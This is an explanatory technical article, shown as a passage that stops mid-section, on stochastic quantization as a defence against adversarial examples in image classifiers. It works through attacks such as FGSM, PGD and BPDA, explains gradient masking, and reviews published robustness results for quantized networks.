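# Stochastic quantization as a defence against adversarial examples

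## What is stochastic quantization, and what counts as robustness?

Stochastic quantization restricts numbers to a small set of permitted values, called levels, and rounds each number at random to the level just above or just below it. Engineers adopted it to train neural networks with low-precision arithmetic, which takes less computation. Since 2017 researchers have also tried it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. They hope that an attacker will struggle to tune a tiny change to a model whose numbers round differently from one run to the next. Several groups have reported gains, but a robustness figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and the usual attacks depend on gradients, which any kind of rounding disturbs.

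### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. It returns a probability for each class, and the most probable class is its answer. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. Work on image-recognition networks followed about a decade later, where the changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice.

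*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change every input by at most ε, the most damaging attack changes each one by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the output by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.031 the output shifts by about 9.5, although no single pixel changes visibly.

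Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its pushes up and down mostly cancel. Training on it also gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. A common value is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. With that budget, the attacker can change a pixel value of 0.30 to anything between about 0.27 and 0.33.

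A model's clean accuracy is the percentage of untouched test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an undefended network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 94.05%, but its robust accuracy was 0.00% under a ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

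### How the standard attacks work

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer on input x gets further from the true label y. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to raise the loss. Ideally the attacker would find the worst change within the budget:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with no entry larger than ε in size

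Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so practical attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. It takes little computation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible attack. A model can classify an image correctly after an FGSM attack and still have many adversarial examples near that image.

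Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which after each step moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. With α = 2/255, ten steps could move a pixel by 20/255, but the projection limits the change to 8/255. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved loss surface. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and run the procedure several times. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD has become the standard benchmark attack.

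PGD's standing rests largely on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence for the ordinary networks they examined, but it applies poorly to a network with a rounding step inside, where the gradient may hold no information.

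### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or must work from a substitute model. NIST places a range of grey-box cases in between, and calls an attack adaptive if it explicitly accounts for the defence in use.

For a randomized model, the white-box case must also specify what the attacker knows about the randomness, since an attacker who could predict every random draw would effectively face a deterministic model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume, as most later work does, that the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draws the defender will make.

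An attacker without access to a model's internals can still fool it with a transfer attack, which involves crafting adversarial examples on one model and using them against another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes such an attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The attackers sent 800 queries to each service, trained a simple substitute model on the outputs, and ran FGSM on the substitute with a large perturbation budget of 0.3. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the resulting images and Google's 88.94%.

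Transfer attacks are still usually the weaker kind, and a network's measured accuracy can vary considerably with the attack used. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, for a CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 64% under transfer attacks and 46% under white-box PGD. Only the lower figure is a useful guide to worst-case accuracy, and even that is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. This result has held up. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the same defence with a budget of 0.031 and measured 47%. Many other results have not held up, and NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests and then seeing stronger attacks break them.

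### Deterministic and stochastic rounding

Quantization needs a grid of levels. The distance between neighbouring levels is the quantization step, Δ. Deterministic rounding always sends the same value to the same level, normally the nearest. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbours at random. If a is the level just below x, then

x becomes a + Δ with probability p = (x − a)/Δ, and a with probability 1 − p

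so the closer a level is, the likelier the rounding is to land on it.

With levels 0, 0.5 and 1, the spacing Δ is 0.5, and nearest rounding always sends a pixel of 0.30 to 0.5. Stochastic rounding sends it to 0.5 with probability 0.30/0.5 = 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4. The mean is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30, the original value. Stochastic rounding is unbiased because this holds for any pixel value x: if a is the level below x and p is the probability of rounding up, the mean is a + pΔ = x.

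The variance measures how far the result scatters around that mean. The rounding error is (1 − p)Δ with probability p and −pΔ with probability 1 − p. Squaring both errors and weighting them by their probabilities gives

variance = p(1 − p)Δ²

For the pixel of 0.30, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06. The formula is a special case of one in *Non-asymptotic moment bounds for random variables rounded to non-uniformly spaced sets* (2020), which also covers every power of the error and unevenly spaced levels. The variance peaks at Δ²/4 when x is halfway between two levels. Liu and colleagues write the same bound as 1/(4N²), where N is the number of steps between 0 and 1, and adjust N to control the amount of randomness.

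| Pixel | Nearest rounding | Chance of rounding to 0.5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | tie | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.0225 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first and last rows matter for a defence. A value exactly on a level always rounds to itself, so its variance is zero, as *Improved stochastic rounding* (2020) also notes. Pure black and pure white pixels therefore never receive noise. An 8-bit image stores every pixel as a multiple of 1/255, so a grid with N = 255 would add no noise at all. An attacker can also exploit this by moving pixels onto levels. With N = 16, no pixel is further than 1/32 from a level, which is just inside a budget of 8/255, so the attacker could remove the noise from the whole image. However, the attacker would then no longer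 be free to move each pixel to wherever it would do the most damage.

Unbiased rounding also preserves the attacker's perturbation on average, although it adds noise. If the attacker raises the pixel from 0.30 to 0.33, the chance of rounding up rises from 0.60 to 0.66, and the mean of the rounded value rises to 0.33.

Adding noise drawn uniformly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, then rounding to the nearest level, produces the same odds. The pixel of 0.30 becomes a random value between 0.05 and 0.55, and 60% of that range lies above the midpoint of 0.25. In *Relaxed Quantization for Discretized Neural Networks*, Louizos, Reisser and colleagues (2018) use this view to place stochastic rounding in a wider family, where other kinds of noise can move a value to more distant levels. Stochastic quantization covers that whole family, including methods that choose the quantizer itself at random. The ideal rule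 is exactly unbiased, but *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* (2025) shows that a natural implementation becomes biased when the hardware supplies only a few random bits per number.

*Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values* (Ma, Yu and Drineas, 2026) traces stochastic rounding to numerical analysis in the 1940s and 1950s, so it did not begin as a security measure. Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*, brought it into deep learning because nearest rounding turns every weight update smaller than half a rounding step into zero, while stochastic rounding lets some of them through. It is still used for this purpose, for instance in the 4-bit optimizer memory designed for training language models in *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

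### Where the rounding goes, and how to read the answer

A defender can round the input pixels, the weights (the parameters learned in training), or the activations (the values passed between layers). *A Survey on Methods and Theories of Quantized Neural Networks* (Guo, 2018) also lists gradients, but those matter only during training. Rounding the input acts directly on the attacker's perturbation, while rounding weights or activations changes the function that the network applies to the perturbed input.

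When the randomness is drawn matters at least as much. If a defender draws the rounding once and keeps it, the network is deterministic, and a white-box attacker can treat it as such. Methods that use randomness only in training also produce deterministic networks. Louizos and colleagues return to nearest rounding at test time, and *Faults That Fortify* (2026) takes its randomness from the errors of graphics chips running at reduced voltage during training, but leaves inference deterministic.

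The network is random under attack only if the defender redraws, usually once per forward pass (each time the network processes an input). Liu and colleagues redraw more often in spiking neural networks, whose units exchange binary pulses over a series of time steps. They round every pixel afresh at each of eight steps. The average of eight draws of the 0.30 pixel has a variance of 0.06/8 = 0.0075, so averaging removes much of the noise before the network produces its output. Signal engineers have long used this effect, which they call stochastic resonance. They quantize several randomly perturbed copies of a signal and combine them, which recovers detail finer than the quantization step, as *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) explains.

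A random network can also give different predictions for the same image, so the defender needs a rule for picking one. The simplest is to use a single random draw of the network. Another is to average the class probabilities over many draws, which approximates the average over all possible draws, called the expected classifier. A third is to take a majority vote over the top class from each draw.

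These rules can give different answers. Suppose the image with the 0.30 pixel shows a cat, and the network classifies images as cat or dog. It gives cat a probability of 0.9 when the pixel rounds to 0, and 0.4 when it rounds to 0.5. A single draw gives cat only 40% of the time. The averaged probability of cat is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60, so averaging gives cat. A majority vote over many draws gives dog, because 60% of the draws give dog. A random model's robust accuracy therefore means little without knowing which rule the tester used. The number of tries the attacker gets also matters. If a single-draw model is right on 90% of draws, it has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake when the same image is submitted ten times.

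### Flat gradients, the straight-through estimator and gradient masking

Rounding causes a problem for anyone who needs gradients. Suppose a model has one pixel x and a loss of (1 − v)², where v is x rounded to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, v jumps from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.25 and then to 1 at x = 0.75, so the loss drops from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0. The slope of the loss is zero everywhere except at the two jumps, where it is undefined.

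People who train quantized networks ran into this problem first, and they usually get round it with the straight-through estimator. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the method to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass rounds as normal, but the backward pass, which computes the gradient, treats rounding as the identity function, as though v were x. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting estimate clearly biased, though it has the right sign for a single layer, and they found that networks trained well with it.

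An attacker starts at x = 0.30 with a budget of 0.06. The pixel rounds to 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The true gradient is zero, so FGSM has no direction to move in, and PGD doesn't move either if it starts from the same point. The model will therefore look perfectly robust to anyone who runs these attacks as written. But at x = 0.24, which is within the budget, the pixel rounds to 0 and the loss rises to 1.

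This is called gradient masking. The model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, but adversarial examples still exist. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which warns that such models often remain vulnerable to adversarial examples made for a smooth version of the same model. Masking can also be unintentional. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes networks that learn during training to weaken some attacks, and compares this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

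The straight-through estimator that trainers use works just as well for attackers. It gives the gradient at x = 0.30 as the slope of (1 − v)² at v = 0.5, which is −1, so FGSM moves the pixel down by the full 0.06, to 0.24. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from Athalye and colleagues, extends the idea to other steps that have no useful gradient.

With stochastic rounding, the loss for any single draw is still a staircase, but its jumps are in random places. The average loss over all draws has no jumps. Between the levels 0 and 0.5 it equals 1 − 1.5x, so its slope is −1.5. An attacker who applies the straight-through estimator to each draw gets a gradient of −1 when the pixel rounds to 0.5 and −2 when it rounds to 0. At x = 0.30 these average to −1.4, which is slightly off the true slope but has the same sign, and FGSM and PGD use only the sign. Averaging gradients over many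 draws is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

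## Why does deterministic rounding fail as a defence?

Rounding every pixel to the nearest level can remove small adversarial changes. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, every pixel below 0.25 becomes 0. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise a pixel from 0.10 to at most 0.131, which still rounds to 0. If every pixel lay that far from a threshold, rounding would erase the whole attack.

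Near a threshold, rounding amplifies the attacker's change. A pixel of 0.24 rounds to 0, but the same perturbation of 0.031 raises it to 0.271, which rounds to 0.5. The network receives a change of 0.5, about 16 times the change the attacker made.

For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two effects cancel out. About 6.3% of the pixels lie within 0.031 below one of the thresholds, 0.25 and 0.75. If the attacker raises every pixel by the full budget, the rounded values of those 6.3% jump by 0.5 and the rest don't change. The average shift is 0.031 per pixel, the same as without rounding. Finer levels don't change this average, because more pixels cross a threshold but each one jumps by less.

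So rounding can only help much if the pixels cluster away from the thresholds. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) found that they do in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are close to black or white. If the only levels are 0 and 1, even an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip only the pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding made MNIST classifiers substantially more robust, and Chen and colleagues could prove that some images were safe from any attack within the budget.

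The benefit was smaller on pictures of clothing in the same format, and there was no substantial gain on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of traffic signs. Chen and colleagues then tried fitting the levels to the pixel values common in each dataset, but that didn't make the defence effective either. Spacing the levels widely makes it harder to push a pixel from one level to the next but destroys detail that the classifier needs, and spacing them closely enough to keep that detail leaves many pixels near a boundary, where an attack can push them across.

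### How errors grow through the layers

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, tested networks that round their activations instead of their input. They expected low precision to filter out small disturbances, but it made the networks easier to fool. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network with activations rounded to 5 bits (32 levels) was 9.1 percentage points less accurate than at full precision, though its clean accuracy barely changed. For a second network, the gap under attack was 25.3 points.

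To find out why, they fed 128 clean images and their adversarial versions through the first layer and measured the distance between the activations before and after rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance when the attacker's budget was below about 3/255 and increased it above that. The distance also grew from layer to layer, especially when the network used fewer bits, so a disturbance that is initially small enough for rounding to reduce can grow until rounding increases it.

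Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, tries to stop this growth. It works on each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a chain of layers the constant is at most the product of the individual ones, so ten layers that each stretch distances by 1.5 could together stretch them by about 58. To hold the factors near 1, Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

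(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers' weight matrices W, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, the penalty is zero and the layer preserves the length of every input. The table gives accuracy (%) with and without the penalty, at β = 0.001.

| Activation precision | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, FGSM | Defensive, clean | Defensive, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
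| Full | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 bits | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 bits | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
| 3 bits | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 bits | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 1 bit | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

The penalty repairs the damage that rounding did. But most of the improvement over the ordinary full-precision network comes from the penalty, which adds 9.8 points without any rounding, while rounding adds at most another 2.7.

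These figures are also for a one-step attack. Under PGD with the same budget, Defensive Quantization raised accuracy from 1% to only 4%. Combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 44% to 50%. On CIFAR-10, adding the method without adversarial training lowered accuracy under a transferred PGD attack from 64% to 50%. This result doesn't support Lin and colleagues' claim that the method consistently improves robustness to black-box attacks.

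The theory also has a gap, because the penalty limits how much the weights stretch distances, but rounding has no Lipschitz constant. For example, 0.249 and 0.251 are 0.002 apart but round to values 0.5 apart, which is a factor of 250. This factor grows without limit as the two values approach the rounding threshold from opposite sides. Keeping disturbances small makes values less likely to cross the threshold, but can't rule it out.

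### Getting a gradient through the rounding step

Threshold crossings leave adversarial examples within the attacker's reach, but plain FGSM and PGD stall at the rounding step. BPDA, the method of Athalye and colleagues, gets round this by using a smooth stand-in for the rounding step, but only when computing gradients:

1. Run the image through the real model, including the rounding, and compute the loss.
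2. Work backwards from the loss to the output of the rounding step in the usual way.
3. At the rounding step, use the slope of the stand-in instead of the true slope of zero, and carry on back to the pixels.
4. Take the usual PGD step with this gradient, and repeat.

When the rounded image resembles the original, the simplest substitute for rounding is the identity function, which gives the straight-through estimator. Athalye and colleagues used it to break a defence that reduced the bit depth of images. Chen and colleagues instead used a weighted average of all the levels, with more weight on nearer ones. With moderately sharp weighting, a pixel of 0.30 becomes about 0.37, and sharper weighting moves it towards the true rounded value of 0.5.

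The stand-in's gradient is only approximately right. *StableQAT* (2026), which proposes a way to train networks at very low precision, attributes noisy and unstable training to this mismatch. An attacker can tolerate more error, since PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry and can take extra steps. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. They also found it important to keep the real rounding in the forward pass, because using the stand-in there too made the attack many times less effective against some defences and useless against others.

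Their best-known example is thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the pixel value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to stop the network from responding almost linearly to its input, because a nearly linear response lets many tiny changes add up.

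Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on such a code, so Buckman and colleagues designed their own attack for discrete inputs. At a budget of 0.031, it left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy, or 80% if the network was also adversarially trained. But adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the 80% to 67%. An attacker who knows the whole model should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the white-box attack was evidently missing adversarial examples that existed.

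For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced entry k with x − k/10, clipped to the range 0 to 1. The pixel of 0.66 then gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the thermometer code, but the unrounded entries have a slope that the attack can use. The attack cut the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at a budget of 0.015, and to 0% at 0.031. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%. This was worse than the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had trained only on examples from the weaker attack.

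### Tests for masking in binary and low-bit networks

Most quantized networks are designed to save memory and computation, but some also look surprisingly robust. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) examined binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Under 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255, full-precision CIFAR-10 networks had almost no accuracy, while networks with binary weights had 27% accuracy in one architecture and 47% in another. When the activations in the second architecture were binary too, accuracy was 78%, falling to 59% when the attack used 20 random restarts.

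Two checks suggested that this robustness was not real. Giving PGD more iterations didn't make it stronger, and examples transferred from a full-precision network did more damage than the white-box attack. But the flat steps in the rounding function can't fully explain these results, because a network that rounds only its weights still responds smoothly to its input.

Gupta and Ajanthan traced the problem to the network's last step, which converts raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. The gradient that flows back from the loss is proportional to p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 120 higher, its probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1 and the other as 0. The gradient is then exactly zero, which stops the attack.

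Gupta and Ajanthan fix this by multiplying the logits by a positive number before computing the loss. For example, multiplying by 1/60 reduces the correct class's lead from 120 to 2, which gives that class a probability of 0.88 and restores the gradient. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the attacker is still attacking the same classifier. They offer two ways to choose the multiplier. One uses the average factor by which the network stretches small input changes, with a cap on the probability of the true class. The other searches for the multiplier that makes the gradient most sensitive to the input.

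With either choice, PGD reduced the accuracy of all five of their CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights to 0.00%, and of all four with binary weights and activations to below 0.5%. A standard alternative loss that avoids the problem by comparing logits directly also reduced a binary-weight network's accuracy from 27% to 0%. This is strong evidence for their diagnosis. On ImageNet, where binary networks usually keep their first and last layers at full precision, ordinary attacks succeeded without any fix.

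Gradients can also vanish because of the activation function. Lin and colleagues rebuilt an earlier defence that passed activations through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, and then rounded them to 2 bits. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 71% under white-box PGD but only 62% under a transferred attack, the same warning sign as for thermometer encoding. When they replaced tanh with a more common activation function, white-box accuracy was 49%, slightly below the 51% of a full-precision network.

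An attack that uses no gradients might seem to avoid all these problems. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compares three gradient-based attacks with two that only query the model. BIM is essentially PGD without a random start. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the logits to look for the smallest change that causes an error. ZOO and SPSA estimate gradients from the model's outputs, ZOO by changing one pixel at a time and SPSA by changing all of them at once in random directions. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks.

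| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations | 1-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 66 | 19 | 18 | 11 |
| BIM | 7 | 66 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| SPSA | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 56 | 83 | 73 | 0 |

The 2-bit network seemed almost immune when tested with ZOO, but SPSA reduced its accuracy to zero. ZOO struggles because rounding turns the loss into a staircase. In the earlier one-pixel model, the loss is (1 − v)², where v is the rounded pixel, and the slope can be estimated by nudging the pixel by 0.0001 in each direction. At 0.30 the loss doesn't change, so the estimated slope is zero. At the threshold of 0.25 the loss falls by 0.75, which gives a slope of −3,750. Neither estimate is much use to an attacker. Bernhard and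 colleagues think SPSA copes better because its estimates suit noisy functions.

The fully binary network is the only one that may keep some real robustness, though not much. Its accuracy was 66% under BIM but 16% under SPSA with a similar perturbation budget. The Carlini–Wagner figure of 11% is less comparable, because that attack has no fixed budget and changed the most affected pixel by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.03 for the others. Even without an attack, the binary network's accuracy was only 79%.

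The two studies seem to conflict over networks that round only their weights. Bernhard and colleagues found no sign of masking in these networks, while Gupta and Ajanthan found a great deal. This is probably because Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers at full precision, as in the ImageNet networks where Gupta and Ajanthan also found no masking.

### Are quantized networks weaker or stronger?

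Studies disagree about whether ordinary quantization protects a network. Lin and colleagues conclude that it makes networks weaker, and Bernhard and colleagues that it offers very little protection. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. Some of the five attacks it tested succeeded often, but the attacks generally had to distort images more to fool quantized networks than full-precision ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the distortion a successful attack uses is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work, and an attack with poor gradients tends to overshoot.

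Undefended networks are also a poor basis for comparison, because a good attack leaves them with almost no accuracy at any precision. Adversarially trained networks are more informative. Under Gupta and Ajanthan's improved PGD attack, a full-precision one kept 47% accuracy and three binary ones kept between 39% and 42%. This result and the small deficit that Lin and colleagues found at 2 bits suggest that coarse rounding makes networks slightly less robust when the attack works properly. Part of the gap may reflect lower clean accuracy.

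At 8 bits, which is common in commercial devices, the difference nearly disappears. *AERIAL* (2026) covers networks that classify recordings of brain activity. Direct attacks left 8-bit versions with about 22.5% accuracy, and attacks transferred from the full-precision version left about 22.7%. For networks trained with rounding, the gradients at the two precisions pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical directions.

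Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, argue that the robustness other researchers have seen in 8-bit networks comes partly from unsuitable attacks. They sent 50,000 images to a CIFAR-10 network designed for small devices and received only the predicted labels. They then trained a substitute network on those labels and used it to create adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 8/255. These lowered the original network's accuracy by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%, while the best attack based on the model's output scores lowered it by only 19.7 points. Against full-precision networks, existing attacks did better than theirs, which fits ZOO's difficulty with staircase functions. But 38% still overstates the network's robustness, because an attacker with a copy of it could apply BPDA directly.

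Adversarial examples transfer less easily at lower precision. Bernhard and colleagues found that examples made at one bit-width (1 to 4 bits, or full precision) often failed at another, and that the gradients of networks at different bit-widths were nearly perpendicular. They suggest that rounding can send a clean and a perturbed value to the same level in one network but not in another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim almost the opposite in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a review of language models on local devices. They say that transfer attacks often work better against quantized models than against full-precision ones. Bernhard and colleagues' results suggest that this can't be a general rule.

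Tiny changes to an image may transfer poorly to quantized networks, but adversarial patches can transfer well. An adversarial patch is a small, visible pattern that the attacker places on an image and can alter freely. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) made 6-by-6-pixel patches on full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and applied them to quantized ones. One type of patch succeeded 86–89% of the time at full precision and 73–77% of the time at 2 bits. A second type's success rate dropped further, to 41–50% at 2 bits. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) also reports that patches transfer well across bit-widths and network architectures.

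Guesmi and colleagues also found that the cosine similarity between the gradients at full precision and at 2 bits was only about 0.05. But the gradient maps had similar edges and textures, with a similarity of 0.80 on a measure of edge orientation. Their defence, TriQDef, trains one set of weights to run at several bit-widths and penalizes such similarities in the gradients and activations. At 2 bits, it cut the success rate of the first type of patch to 26%, compared with 40% for a network trained on patches. For patch configurations that neither network had seen in training, the rates were 27% and 65%. TriQDef's clean accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 78.2% for ordinary quantized training. Reducing these similarities protects against an attacker who has to work from a different version of the network, but an attacker who has the 2-bit version can craft the patch on it directly.

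## How is random rounding supposed to protect a network?

Deterministic rounding fails because its thresholds are fixed, so an attacker can work out which pixels lie near one and push them across. Stochastic rounding has no fixed thresholds, and there are two arguments that this should make a network more robust. The first is that random rounding makes the gradients noisy. Each step of an attack is computed on a differently rounded network, so the steps partly cancel. The second is that random rounding smooths the decision boundary, so a small change to the input shifts the average output gradually instead of making it jump. Researchers often conflate these arguments, but only a smoother boundary can change which adversarial examples exist, since noisy gradients just make them harder to find.

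### Blurred gradients

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa gave an early version of the gradient argument in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017). They tested binary networks and, in one layer, rounded the weights at random on every forward pass. Each step of an attack is then computed on a different network, and the most damaging direction for one network may not be the most damaging for the next. Khan, Sha and colleagues make the same argument for networks that draw their weights from normal distributions in *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

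Suppose a network receives two pixels, A = 0.30 and B = 0.20, and rounds each at random to 0 or 0.5. A rounds up with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The network then estimates the probability that the image shows a cat.

| A rounds to | B rounds to | Chance of this rounding | Estimated probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
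| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

The attacker wants to lower the estimate for cat. Raising A does this when B rounds to 0, but has the opposite effect when B rounds to 0.5. If the network's output changes linearly between the levels, the straight-through estimator gives A a gradient of −0.8 in 60% of draws and +0.6 in the other 40%. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so in ten steps it raises A six times and lowers it four times on average. With steps of 2/255, A ends up only about 4/255 higher, half the usual budget.

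Most of PGD's steps move B in the wrong direction. B's gradient is −1.2 when A rounds to 0 and +0.2 when A rounds to 0.5. A rounds to 0.5 more often, so PGD usually lowers B, although raising it would reduce the estimate for cat more on average. After ten steps, the average estimate for cat has hardly changed.

An attacker can fix this by averaging the gradients over many draws before taking the sign. The averages are −0.24 for A and −0.36 for B, so the attacker raises both pixels by the full budget. Khan and colleagues concede that one might expect the randomness to average out, but report that it greatly weakened the attacks in their experiments. But the gradient attacks they describe take each gradient from a single forward pass, so the results don't show what would happen with averaging.

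Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, describe the effect geometrically. If a classifier is linear in its inputs, an attack δ fails exactly when

m / (‖g‖ · cos α) > ‖δ‖

Here m is the margin, the true class's lead over its closest rival, and ‖g‖ is the steepest rate at which the margin can fall. α is the angle between the attack and the direction of steepest fall for the defender's random draw. If α is 90° or more, the attack fails whatever its size. With m = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, an attack in the steepest direction needs a length of 0.5, and one that is 60° off needs a length of 1. If the attacker averages over more draws, the attack gets closer to the mean gradient, which reduces the typical angle.

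Däubener and Fischer argue that some protection remains even if the attacker averages over unlimited draws, because the defender's own draw still varies. That is true of individual draws, but by their own algebra the average fall in the margin depends only on the mean gradient and the attack. The draws in which the attack does less damage than average balance those in which it does more. The defender can therefore reduce the average fall only by having a small mean gradient, which is a property of the average classifier and does not come from confusing the attacker.

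Transfer attacks can separate the two effects because they don't use the defender's gradients. Galloway and colleagues ran one on handwritten digits, with perturbations limited to 0.3. Adversarially trained binary networks kept 95–96% accuracy without random rounding, but only 56–78% with it. The researchers concluded that adversarial training had improved the decision boundary, while random rounding had mainly confused the attacker.

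### A blurred boundary

A classifier with a single input pixel illustrates the boundary argument. It outputs 1 when the pixel rounds to 0.5 and 0 when it rounds to 0. Under stochastic rounding, its expected output is the chance of rounding up, which is 2x for a pixel value x between the two levels. Adding 8/255 to the pixel raises the expected output by about 0.063, wherever the pixel starts. Under nearest rounding, the same change either has no effect or switches the output from 0 to 1.

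| Pixel before and after | Output with nearest rounding | Expected output with stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.131 | 0 → 0 | 0.20 → 0.26 |
| 0.24 → 0.271 | 0 → 1 | 0.48 → 0.54 |
| 0.30 → 0.331 | 1 → 1 | 0.60 → 0.66 |
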